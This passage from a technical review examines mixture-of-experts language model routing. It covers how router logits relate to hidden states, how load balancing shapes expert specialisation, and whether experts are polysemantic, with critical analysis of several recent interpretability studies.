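The main claim of Wang and colleagues is that expert specialisation comes from the way the model arranges its hidden states, and not from anything special about routers. Their first proposition bounds how far apart the logits of two tokens can be. Let $\Pi$ project onto the $r$ directions that account for most of the hidden states' squared length in some set of text. Then for any two hidden states $x_i$ and $x_j$ in that set,

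$$\|Rx_i - Rx_j\| \;\le\; \|R\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x_i - x_j)\| \;+\; \|R(I-\Pi)(x_i - x_j)\|$$

The proof first splits the difference $x_i - x_j$ into the part inside those directions and the part outside. Because the router is linear, the change in the logits is the sum of the changes caused by the two parts, so its length is at most the sum of their lengths. The proof then bounds the change caused by the first part using $\|R\Pi\|$, the most that the router can stretch any vector in those directions.

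This holds for any matrix, trained or not. The conclusion that similar hidden states get similar logits also assumes that the second term is small. Wang and colleagues checked this in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where 1,200 of the 2,048 directions captured nearly all of the difference between pairs of tokens. The actual differences in logits were far below the bound, as expected from a worst-case estimate.

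They tested the prediction in the middle layers of five models by comparing all pairs of tokens within each of 16 web documents. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar logits. Pairs with different hidden states had logits that were sometimes similar and sometimes not, so the plots formed a triangle. Similar logits don't imply similar hidden states because two hidden states that differ only in blind directions have identical logits, however far apart they are. The plots therefore show that similarity of hidden states isn't necessary for similar expert usage, although the paper's abstract calls it "both necessary and sufficient" to explain it.

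It isn't quite sufficient either, because the proposition is about logits, not selections. If two tokens' logit vectors are a distance $\delta$ apart, the gap between any two experts' logits can differ by up to $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$ from one token to the other. When the lowest-ranked selected expert leads the next expert by less than that, two very similar tokens may go to different experts.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping only the strongest directions in the hidden states and running the router on what remained. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but even with 1,200 of 2,048 directions kept, the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens. This is causal evidence because the test changed the router's actual input. It also qualifies the view that a few large coordinates drive the router, since Ye and colleagues probed only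 the top-ranked expert, while these models select several. The 40% probably overstates the disruption, because a new expert in sixth place may only have swapped places with another selected expert.

### What load balancing takes out

Wang and colleagues' second proposition concerns directions that all the hidden states share. They write each hidden state as $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and the $\xi_i$ are independent variations that average to zero. They replace the usual load-balancing penalty with a simpler one, the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and an even split over the $E$ experts.

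If the logits $z$ are small, softmax is nearly linear, and expert $e$ gets the probability

$$\text{softmax}(z)_e \approx \frac{1}{E} + \frac{z_e - \bar z}{E}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. Averaging over all tokens cancels the $\xi_i$ and leaves only the logits that come from $\mu$. The penalty is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{E^2}\sum_e \left((R\mu)_e - \overline{R\mu}\right)^2$$

It vanishes only when $\mu$ adds the same amount to every logit, in which case $\mu$ does not affect routing. Intuitively, if a direction present in every token raised some experts' logits more than others', those experts would get too many tokens.

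The derivation makes strong assumptions. Its linear approximation is already poor when one expert's logit is 2 and most of the others are near 0. The derivation also leaves out the model's main task, predicting text, which may lead the router to use the shared direction. Wang and colleagues therefore expect real routers to weaken shared directions but not remove them.

They report this for gpt-oss-20b, which they note was trained with a load-balancing penalty. Its hidden states become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 its logits don't, and its router puts less weight on the shared direction. They didn't find this suppression in Trinity-Mini or Moonlight, which balance load by adjusting a bias on each expert's logit instead of using a penalty. Both models also used a different optimiser, Muon, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so its router had less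 to suppress. The comparison fits the proposition but can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the optimiser.

What counts as shared depends on which tokens the penalty averages over. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most training software computes the penalty separately on each processor or group of processors, which may hold only a few sequences. If all of those sequences are computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts. An expert for code then raises the penalty, even if the training data as a whole contain enough other text to balance it.

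To remedy this, they added up the expert counts across processors, so the load had to balance only over the whole batch. They trained models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. With balancing over small batches, each expert's share of tokens was nearly the same for code, mathematics and literature. With balancing over the whole batch, the shares differed clearly by subject, and many experts ran for more than 20% of mathematical tokens. The models also predicted text better. In one run of the smallest model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 8.167 to 8.038.

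The improvement comes from the variety of tokens in a larger batch, rather than from the less noisy load estimate that more tokens give. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the penalty on small sets of tokens drawn at random from the whole batch. These sets were as small as before but as varied as the full batch, and perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with full-batch balancing. In a longer run, switching to full-batch balancing after a tenth of training recovered only about half of the gain, which suggests that routers settle early.

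Together, these results suggest why language might be hard to find in the visible part. Nearly all the tokens in a document share one language, so within a small batch, language acts much like the shared direction $\mu$, and the penalty discourages the router from using it. The same is true of a document's topic. It is not true of token identity or position, which vary within every document, so this can be only part of the explanation. If this explanation is right, a model balanced over whole batches should have more information about language in its visible part than an otherwise identical model balanced over small ones.

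### How routers and experts come to match

Load balancing accounts for some of what routers ignore. What they respond to depends on how training builds up their rows. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derived the updates. The logit of expert $i$ is $r_i \cdot x$, so the derivative of the training loss with respect to the row $r_i$ is some number times $x$. Inside the expert, each neuron in the first layer also starts by taking a dot product of its weights with $x$, so the derivative for those weights is another number times the same $x$:

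$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma_i\,x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}}\mathcal{L} = \delta_{i,k}\,x$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ are the input weights of neuron $k$ in expert $i$. Without a load-balancing penalty, a token changes only the router rows and weights of the experts that process it. Over training, an expert's router row and input weights therefore become weighted sums of the same hidden states. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

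It may also explain the correlation of 0.6 between router weights and coordinate sizes. An update proportional to $x$ is largest in the coordinates where $x$ is largest, so those coordinates would end up with large weights even if they were no more useful for routing than small ones. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the update for each coordinate, which should weaken the effect but may not remove it.

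The derivation doesn't guarantee coupling, because the coefficients $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ differ and can have opposite signs. Ahrac and colleagues therefore tested whether an expert with a higher logit also responds more strongly to the token. Among the selected experts, it did in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The difference between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. In OLMoE, the selected experts responded more strongly in all 16 layers, on both of the expert's input matrices. In Qwen3, this held in every layer for one matrix but in only 13 of 48 layers for the other. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one matrix showed almost no difference.

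In OLMoE, they also removed from each selected expert's input the component along its own router row, keeping the selection and the weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this damaged the model's predictions 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction. In the remaining layer, it slightly improved them. The removed components may have been larger than the comparison ones, since router rows tend to favour large coordinates. Even so, the result suggests that experts also compute with the visible part, which counts against treating it as a pure control signal, as Ye and colleagues do when they call the two parts "control" and "content".

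If a router row is mostly a summary of the tokens its expert has processed, a plain average of their hidden states might replace it. Ahrac and colleagues built a router that keeps a running average of the hidden states sent to each expert and compares new tokens with these averages. In a billion-parameter model, it reached a training perplexity of 15.40, against 15.01 for a learned router balanced by biases. It did worst on rare tokens and on tokens near the boundary between experts. Averaging thus captures much of what a learned router does at this scale.

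An average of hidden states is also an average of their features. If an expert receives text about spices and text about electronics, its row will contain features of both, each in proportion to its frequency and strength. Features that are equally common among every expert's tokens will appear in every row and cancel out when the router compares logits. Such rows would therefore respond to every feature that is more common among one expert's tokens than another's, and there are likely to be many.

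### Do similar rows mean worse routing?

Ahrac and colleagues argue that a load-balancing penalty damages the coupling because it updates every row on every token. They trained two models from the same starting weights, one with the penalty and one with bias-based balancing. Across three layers, the average cosine similarity between rows was about 0.6 with the penalty and between 0.13 and 0.32 with bias-based balancing. They conclude that the penalty makes it harder for the router to distinguish experts.

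The similarity is real, but two things weaken this conclusion. First, similar rows can make the same distinctions as dissimilar ones. The rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) have −1, yet both pairs give the same difference between the two logits for every hidden state because the shared 3 cancels. A large shared component is also compatible with the second proposition of Wang and colleagues, which requires only that the shared direction affect all the logits equally. Second, the model with the more similar rows had only a slightly higher training perplexity, 15.09 against 15.01.

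The other is that the penalty may not be the cause. Its derivative with respect to the logit of expert $j$ on a given token is proportional to

$$p_j\left(f_j - \sum_i f_i\,p_i\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the token's routing probability for expert $j$ and $f_j$ is that expert's share of the load. Summed over all experts, this is zero. The penalty pushes some rows towards the token and others away from it by the same total amount, so under plain gradient descent it can't add a common component to all of them. With AdamW, which these runs used, the cancellation is only approximate.

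The run with the load-balancing penalty also had a second penalty that the other run lacked, the router z-loss, which discourages large logits. The z-loss's derivative has the same sign for every expert, so it can push all the rows in one direction. A third run with the load-balancing penalty but no z-loss would show which penalty makes the rows alike.

Coupling doesn't imply that each expert has its own part of the hidden-state space. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, described each expert by the 128 directions that best capture the hidden states it receives. In six models, the directions for different experts differed about as much as the directions for all of one expert's tokens differed from those for small neighbourhoods of the same tokens. Still, the selected experts' directions captured a token's hidden state better than those of other experts with a similar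 load, which left between 1.01 and 1.9 times as much of it unexplained, with a median of 1.28. Tian and colleagues conclude that routers choose well-suited experts from a shared region, without assigning each one a separate part of the space.

### Is the visible part superposed?

A small visible part isn't by itself evidence of router superposition, because a router that responded to only 20 features would have one too. The probes on the largest coordinates would also fit such a router well. The truncation test of Wang and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, since the lower-ranked selections depend on weak directions that a router with a few strong features wouldn't need. But the case for superposition still rests mainly on comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions.

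Low probe scores for language or token identity could mean either that the information is missing from the visible part of the hidden state, or that it is there but obscured by interference from other features.

None of these studies measured interference in the router's logits by comparing the images of known features. Chaudhari and colleagues used a standard measure of overlap, the sum of a feature's squared dot products with all other features, but applied it to the weights inside toy experts.

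Lasy and colleagues came closest to the missing measurement. They estimated how much each latent of a sparse autoencoder adds to an expert's routing margin. For a latent with strength $a$ and direction $d$, and an expert $i$ whose closest rival is $j$, the contribution is roughly

$$a\,d \cdot (r_i - r_j)$$

They also ranked latents by the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and the router's rows. When each expert had only a few latents, those chosen by this ranking predicted routing worse than those chosen by margin contribution, so alignment with a row is a poor guide to influence. But they used these numbers to choose which latents to describe for each expert, and didn't report how much the latents' effects overlap.

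Adding up the overlaps would reveal little. If we scale the images of 131,072 latents to length 1 in 31 dimensions, each latent's squared overlaps with the others must sum to at least 4,227 on average, however training has arranged them, and random directions would give 4,228. A useful measurement would keep the images at their real lengths and weight each pair by how often both latents are active on the same token. If most images were tiny, or if latents with large images were rarely active together, thousands of features could act on a router's 31 dimensions and their overlap could still cause few routing mistakes.

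## Is an expert selected for one concept or for many unrelated ones?

A router could have badly overlapping logits and still send each expert a coherent kind of text. Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert runs for a collection of fine-grained features with little in common, which they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. They reject the domain specialisation hypothesis, the view many people have of a mixture of experts, in which one expert handles medicine, another mathematics and another Romance languages. If the superposed hypothesis is right, polysemantic routing is normal in trained models.

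The two hypotheses differ only when there are more narrow categories of text than experts, as is the case for any real language model. At least one expert must then handle several categories, which may or may not be related.

### Why unlike concepts might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect unrelated concepts to share an expert. The first is that this reduces interference. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that often occurred together tended to get orthogonal directions, while features that rarely did could share neurons with little interference. The same might be true of experts, since the features an expert handles have to share its neurons. If spices and preprocessor directives almost never appear on the same token, one expert can handle both with little risk of confusion. Anatomy and diseases often appear together, so they would interfere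 less in different experts.

But in those toy models every neuron ran on every input, whereas a router selects only a few experts, which favors putting related features in the same expert. Suppose a token has four features that often occur together, each of which needs its own computation, and the layer selects two experts. If the four computations are in four different experts, the token misses two of them, but if two experts hold two each, it can get all four. Related concepts may also share some computation, so that one expert can handle both with fewer neurons. Spreading related features across experts reduces interference inside each expert, but it also makes a token more likely to miss an expert it needs, a drawback missing from the interference argument.

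The other reason is load balancing. Experiments by Qiu and colleagues showed that balancing over small batches makes the router spread each topic over all the experts, so no expert can specialize in a topic such as medicine. But this may not have happened in the models discussed here. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE was trained on batches of 4 million tokens and that OpenAI hasn't published the figure for gpt-oss. Even at 4,000 tokens per document, a batch of 4 million tokens contains a thousand documents, which should cover many topics.

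The argument could still hold if OLMoE's training software computed the penalty separately on each processor's share of the batch. Qiu and colleagues fitted only two sequences on each processor for their 15-billion-parameter model and one for their 43-billion-parameter model. We therefore can't tell from the size of the whole batch whether the argument holds.

Balancing load over small batches doesn't push unrelated concepts into the same expert. A router that has to balance a single medical article could send verbs to one expert, punctuation to another and word endings to a third. Each expert would then handle tokens from many topics but still have a coherent role. So the load-balancing argument gives us a reason to expect experts that don't specialize by topic, but not experts that lack any theme.

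### From features to a description of an expert

Testing the hypotheses requires a list of the features that lead the router to select each expert. Lasy and colleagues' RouterInterp method builds this list from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For each latent $f$ active on a token, the method estimates its contribution $c_{if}$ to the routing margin of expert $i$, the gap between the expert's logit and the $k$-th highest logit among the other experts. The estimate ignores the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the possibility that removing the latent would change which of the other experts has the $k$-th highest logit.

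A latent that raises an expert's margin on every token tells us little about when the router selects that expert. The attribution score therefore compares two averages:

$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}\left[c_{if}^+ \mid i \text{ selected}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[c_{if}^+ \mid i \text{ not selected}\right]$$

Here $c_{if}^+$ is the contribution with negative values set to zero. If a latent for spices adds an average of 0.5 to an expert's margin on tokens routed to that expert and 0.05 on other tokens, it scores 0.45. A latent for commas that adds an average of 0.5 in both groups scores zero.

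Each latent then goes to at most one expert, with higher scores taking priority, and each expert keeps its top latents. Lasy and colleagues used the top 20 to measure how varied an expert's features are and the top 45 to describe the expert in words.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, writes the description. For each latent it reads passages where the latent is active and the expert runs, next to passages where the latent is active and the expert doesn't run. Its instructions are to merge groups that show the same pattern and to keep different patterns apart. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then reads the description and 100 new passages with some tokens highlighted. In 15 of them, the router sent the highlighted tokens to the expert. In the other 85, it never selected the expert at all. Luna judges whether each passage fits the description, and its answers give an F1 score,

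$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts hits, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. A perfect description scores 1. On a small sample of 150 passages, Luna agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

### Eleven clusters out of twenty

The most direct test of the two hypotheses doesn't use these scores. Lasy and colleagues generated a short description of each latent, turned the descriptions into vectors with a model that places similar sentences close together, and grouped the vectors into about 50 clusters. They then counted how many clusters each expert's 20 latents fell into. The average was 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. They take a coherent domain to predict 1, and completely disjoint features to predict close to 20. Twenty latents drawn at random from 50 clusters of equal size would fall into

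$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. The experts are therefore about a third of the way from random towards a single cluster.

This rules out one narrow subject per expert. It is weaker evidence against broad subjects, because a predicted count of 1 is too strict. In both models, an evenly loaded expert runs on an eighth of all tokens. If every token belonged to one of 50 equally common clusters, an expert would need about six clusters to fill its share, even if the router sorted the text perfectly. The count doesn't show whether those clusters are related. For example, clusters on contracts, patents and court rulings give the same count as clusters on contracts, knitting and tennis. Comparing the average distance between an expert's latents with the distance between randomly chosen ones would be more informative.

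Assigning each latent to only one expert may also inflate the count. Several experts run on every token, so two of them could both run mainly for medicine. The one with the higher scores would take the best medical latents, and the other's list would be filled with its next-highest-scoring latents. Exclusive assignment is useful for writing descriptions that tell experts apart, but it's a poor measure of how varied each expert is. The size of the effect is hard to guess. The lists for one layer of gpt-oss-20b use only 640 of 131,072 latents, so there are probably other medical latents left for the second expert, but they may not score highly enough to make its top 20. Repeating the count without the restriction would measure the effect.

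The random figure is also uncertain because it assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal sizes would favour Lasy and colleagues. If five of the 50 clusters held half of the latents, a random draw would fall into only 13.4 clusters on average, and 11.3 would be much closer to random.

The result doesn't support the interference argument. If routers kept related features apart, an expert's latents should be more varied than a random draw. They appear to be less varied, even though exclusive assignment probably raises the count. This doesn't refute the argument, because two features can be similar in meaning and still rarely occur on the same token. But it does suggest that something in training groups related features together, though too weakly to give each expert a single subject.

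### Needing many features

Lasy and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from a token's active latents whether the router selects a given expert. The average F1 over experts was 0.730 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b and 0.740 at layer 11 of OLMoE. Using an equal number of the hidden state's own coordinates instead of latents gave 0.586 and 0.666. Predicting from the token alone, by counting which experts it usually went to, gave 0.296 and 0.564, and always answering yes would score about 0.22.

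A classifier with the router's full input could in principle score 1, so the shortfall measures what the latents miss. Part of the shortfall comes from poor reconstruction. At layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder is least accurate, the latents score only 0.439, and the hidden state's own coordinates score higher.

Another part must arise because the autoencoders read the hidden state before the layer's attention step, and so miss anything that this step brings in from other tokens. This could make an expert look more scattered than it is. For example, attention might bring in the fact that a passage is a laboratory report, and the router might select the expert because of that fact. The latents for microscopes and diodes would then look like unrelated triggers, because the feature that connects them is added after the point where the autoencoder reads the hidden state. By layer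 20, earlier attention steps should already have brought in most such facts, so this probably isn't the main explanation for the 11.3 clusters. Autoencoders trained on the router's actual input would avoid this problem.

The predictions improved as the classifiers saw more of each token's active latents. These are the scores for two layers of gpt-oss-20b:

| Latents kept per token | F1 at layer 12 | F1 at layer 20 |
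|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| 8 | 0.267 | 0.617 |
| 32 | 0.632 | 0.749 |
| 128 | 0.730 | 0.789 |

Lasy and colleagues read this as a sign of polysemantic experts. It does show that a single latent rarely determines whether an expert is selected. But an expert that ran for all medical text and nothing else would produce the same pattern, even though the latents that predict it would all be related to medicine. A dictionary of 131,072 latents would probably split medicine into hundreds of pieces, such as dosages, bones and hospital departments. A classifier that saw only one latent per token would often get one unrelated to medicine, such as a latent for plural nouns, and would improve as it saw more.

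The descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, while a lookup table of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The paper's October 2026 text therefore reports an improvement of about 65% on gpt-oss-20b, but Lasy and colleagues' abstract in the ICML listings reports 77%. A typical description for gpt-oss-20b correctly matches about 10 of the 15 passages where the expert ran and wrongly matches about 11 of the other 85.

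Descriptions written from whole passages that were not sorted by latent scored 0.42. These descriptions tended to be too broad, while those written from lists of frequent token pairs tended to be too narrow. We would expect this pattern if experts had several separate functions. But descriptions also get longer as they draw on more latents, and a longer description of a single broad domain would match more cases too.

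It can be hard to judge whether an expert has a domain, and careful readers could disagree about one randomly chosen example, an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. According to its description, it runs for bruises and other injuries, for code, formulas and legal citations, for the last pieces of brand names, and for electronic components. Much of this list could be scientific and technical writing, even though the items look unrelated. Both sample passages for the brand-name latent are about microscopes, and the electronic components come from patents and technical specifications. The injuries fit less well, since one of their passages describes a woman's bruised face.

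### Looking for topics in a whole corpus

In 2024, Mistral AI tested whether experts specialize by topic in Mixtral, a model with 8 experts per layer that selects 2 per token. It checked whether text from different sources in the Pile, a large collection with labelled sources such as ArXiv papers and GitHub code, went to different experts. According to Lasy and colleagues, Mistral found little variation between sources and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic.

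Mixtral may have been unusual, though. Wang and colleagues attribute its weak specialisation to sparse upcycling, in which every expert starts as a copy of the feed-forward network of a trained dense model. Experts that start identical may never become very different. Mixtral also has so few experts that each one processes a quarter of all tokens when the load is even, which limits how narrowly an expert can specialise.

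Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 of the Pile's sources. For each expert $i$ and source $u$ they computed

$$\frac{p(u \mid i)}{p(u)}$$

the source's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule, this equals the fraction of the source's tokens that go to the expert divided by the fraction of all tokens that do. An expert that runs on an eighth of all tokens therefore can't score above 8. If experts divided the sources cleanly among themselves, most pairs would score near 0 and a few near 8. In fact most pairs scored close to 1 in the early, middle and late layers that they examined, although some experts had a strong preference for GitHub or ArXiv.

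This is good evidence that experts don't specialize in particular sources. But a source isn't quite a domain, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge, and we wouldn't expect an expert for verbs or for closing brackets to be selected much more often for one source than for another.

Studies that separate the domains more sharply find that experts favor particular domains more clearly. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ran chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese text through six models, including OLMoE and several versions of Qwen. They scored each neuron in each expert by how much it adds to the layer's output on each kind of text. The top neurons for a domain were spread unevenly over many experts, which also held top neurons for other domains. Experts with clearly more than their share of neurons specific to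 one domain made up 13% to 23% of a layer's experts. As a group, they received 4 to 26 percentage points more of the router's selections on that domain than on the others.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two views. An expert can serve several domains and still receive noticeably more of one. Such an expert would appear almost unspecialised in a test for exclusive owners, but specialised in a test for preferences.

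### Experts with narrow labels

Herbst and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, describing experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language) or completing chemical names. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B got a label about the provinces and counties of Iran, and one in OLMoE got a label about the rules of role-playing games.

They ran 2 million tokens of the Pile through each model in snippets of 32 tokens. For each expert, they ranked the snippets by the largest change that the expert made to the hidden state, measured as

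$$g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|$$

which is the expert's weight times the length of its output. They kept the top 40. A language model wrote a label from 20 of these, together with the words that the expert's output made more likely. A second model then had to tell 10 more of the expert's top snippets from 10 top snippets of other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8.

Some of these labels can't cover most of what the expert does. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, so an evenly loaded expert runs on one token in sixteen, and Iranian counties make up far less than a sixteenth of ordinary text. Real loads are uneven, but an expert labeled "Iranian counties" would have to be almost idle for that label to be complete. In OLMoE, an evenly loaded expert would have run on about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but each label is based on the 20 snippets where the expert's output peaked.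 A label may correctly describe where the expert matters most and still leave out nearly everything else the router selects it for.

The scores above 0.8 are not comparable with RouterInterp's 0.49 and 0.60, because F1 depends heavily on the share of passages that are positive. Suppose a description matches 80% of the passages where an expert runs and 10% of those where it doesn't. Its F1 is 0.84 with 10 passages of each kind, as in Herbst and colleagues' test, but 0.68 with 15 positive and 85 negative passages, as in Lasy and colleagues' test. A scorer that always answered yes would get 0.67 in the first test and 0.26 in the second.

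Herbst and colleagues tested their labels on moments when the expert's output was largest, while Lasy and colleagues tested theirs on tokens that the router sent to the expert, regardless of output size. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer, which rejected passages that merely shared a word with the description. When they ran Herbst and colleagues' labelling method under their own conditions, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

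Herbst and colleagues also tested their labels by generating new sentences from them. In "the elephant in the room", for example, one expert should run on the last "the" and make "room" more likely. They tested 30 experts in OLMoE with 20 sentences each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

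The test shows that the expert runs in the situations its labels describe, but not that it runs in few others. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs and helps predict the target word at all is among the top eight. Because the router selects 8 of 64 experts, one chosen at random would be absent from 87.5% of tokens. An expert's absence from 80% of the sentences written for other experts therefore doesn't show that it is exclusive to its own labels.

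Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary into groups of related words, from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far the words each expert promotes depart from the average for its layer. In the late layers of OLMoE, the experts looked much more specialised with narrow groups than with broad ones. They conclude that these experts perform narrow tasks and don't represent broad domains. But splitting groups into smaller ones can only raise this measure or leave it unchanged, so almost any expert would look more specialised with 5,000 groups. The increase in measured specialisation from early to late layers is better evidence because it compares layers using the same groups, although their method for identifying the promoted words works poorly in early layers.

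Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are fully monosemantic. Both groups could be right, since one studied when the router selects an expert and the other studied when the expert's output is large. An expert might run for dozens of unrelated features but change the hidden state substantially for only one of them.

### Language experts and code experts

Other studies report experts that do seem to have a domain. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared routing on translations of the same sentences. They counted an expert as multilingual if the router selected it for a much larger share of tokens in at least one other language than in English, typically by more than 30 percentage points. They found such experts mostly in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, the better a model performed in a language, the more its routing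 for that language resembled its routing for English.

They identified experts for mathematics and medicine in the same way, and found that at this threshold no expert was specialised both for one of these subjects and for another language. If experts combined concepts at random, we might expect some to be specialised for both. But the groups are small. In gpt-oss-20b, 9 of the 512 experts in the layers they targeted met the threshold for mathematics. If a tenth of all experts were specialised for another language, and mathematics experts were as likely to be as any others, there would be a 39% chance that none of the nine was. The lack of overlap is more convincing for the four models together than for any one of them.

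Some of these experts do affect what the model can do. When Bandarkar and colleagues made the router favour the middle-layer mathematics experts on problems in other languages, gpt-oss-20b's average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.5%. Favouring mathematics experts outside the middle layers, or multilingual experts, made the models worse.

The evidence from code comes from pruning, the removal of parts of a trained model. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed the half of each layer's experts that contributed least on a sample of text, measuring each expert's contribution only on the tokens it processed. When the sample was code, Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score for writing programs fell only from 0.558 to 0.541, while its score on general multiple-choice questions fell from 0.721 to 0.503. When they used ordinary web text to choose which experts to remove, code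 generation collapsed, and some models stopped producing coherent output.

The experts differ in how much they contribute to code. If every expert mattered equally for code and for everything else, the choice of sample wouldn't make such a difference. But the half that remains is 64 experts in each layer, far more than a single code expert.

Lasy and colleagues reply that these results show an expert taking part in a language or task, but not that it does nothing else. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an expert in gpt-oss-20b runs on 60% of Spanish tokens, and Spanish makes up 2% of the text. The Spanish tokens that reach the expert are then 1.2% of all tokens, while the expert runs on 12.5% of all tokens. It would easily qualify as a Spanish expert, even though less than a tenth of the tokens it processes would be Spanish. The definitions allow this. *What Gets Activated* (2026)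 defines a domain expert as one with a relative preference for a domain, and explicitly doesn't require exclusivity.

The reply is correct, but it makes the superposed hypothesis very easy to satisfy. Load balancing alone prevents any expert from processing only Spanish when Spanish is rare. It is more useful to ask how much of an expert's work its largest theme accounts for, and whether the rest is related to that theme. Neither activation frequencies on chosen datasets nor a count of clusters shows this.

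### Similar inputs or similar work

The clusters in RouterInterp are based on how similar the inputs are, as described by a language model. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may instead group tokens by functional similarity, meaning the tokens need similar processing. If so, inputs that look unrelated could belong to the same group.

In a label that failed, Herbst and colleagues described an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 snippets contained "i.e.". But the expert also ran on the first letters of "jungle" and "Nissen", and on the drive letters of file paths. Although these inputs share no topic, the expert may be doing one job on all of them, which is working out what follows a short fragment of text. If so, descriptions of the separate features could easily fall into several clusters even though the expert was doing much the same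 thing each time.

Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b. While the model processed the prompt, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon were routed to nearly identical experts. Once the model began to answer the question, the selections diverged. The hidden states for the two texts had become similar despite their different content. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened because the last layers were already preparing the opening of a reply, which is the same whatever the prompt is about.

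This also shows that the two kinds of similarity aren't real alternatives for the router. Its only input is the hidden state, so it can group tokens by the processing they need only if the hidden state already encodes that need. Such tokens are therefore similar inputs to the router, although they look dissimilar to people, who sort text by subject.

But Lasy and colleagues also consider that an expert may hold several disjoint operations and apply a different one to each kind of input. One could test this by comparing what an expert does with two unrelated features that both select it. Mostly the same neurons should produce its output for both features if it uses a single operation, and different neurons if it uses separate ones.

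Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that experts use separate operations for broad domains. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. Part of this gap exists because different domains use different experts, but Zhou and colleagues found that routing alone couldn't account for it, so the neurons that matter within an expert also depend partly on the domain. However, medicine and mathematics are much broader than the features in RouterInterp's lists, and experts might still reuse one operation for narrower pairs. The expert that runs for both spices and preprocessor directives would be a good one to test.

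## Do experts selected together encode features that none encodes alone?

If an expert runs for both spices and preprocessor directives, we can't tell from that expert alone which of the two a token contains. But the router selects several experts for each token, and the others it selects may differ between the two cases. Each set of experts could then have a single meaning even if every expert in it is polysemantic. This would be a combination code. Routers have more than enough possible sets for such a code, but it is much less clear that trained models use them this way.

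### How many sets a router can choose

| Model | Experts selected | Possible sets | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 15.1 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 4,426,165,368 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | about 1.43 trillion | 40.4 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sets, which is the most information that one layer's selection could carry about a token.

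*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) argued for smaller experts by counting the sets of experts a layer can select. A layer that selects 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and selecting 8 of the 64 pieces takes about the same computation and gives over 4 billion sets. *The power of fine-grained experts* (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025) proved a version of this argument. For normally distributed inputs, some layers with many possible sets compute functions that no layer with the same number of active parameters but far fewer sets can approximate well.

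They illustrate it with a model that answers questions on three topics in three languages. If one expert runs per token, the model needs nine experts, one for each combination of topic and language. If two run, it needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages. Each expert still has a single meaning, as in the earlier example of Spanish verbs, and the pair identifies the combination.

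The theorem concerns what some layer could compute, not what training produces. It also doesn't require the experts to interact. In the simplest version of the proof, each expert outputs a fixed vector regardless of its input, so the layer outputs the sum of the selected experts' vectors. The vectors can be chosen so that every set of experts gives a different sum.

### How many sets trained models use

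A router can balance its load perfectly and still use very few sets of experts. Suppose the 32 experts in a layer of gpt-oss-20b formed eight fixed teams of four, all equally common. Every expert would run on an eighth of all tokens, but the selection would carry only 3 bits, and any one member would identify the other three. Sets also carry less information if some experts run on nearly every token. If two of the four never changed, there would be only 435 possible sets, or 8.8 bits.

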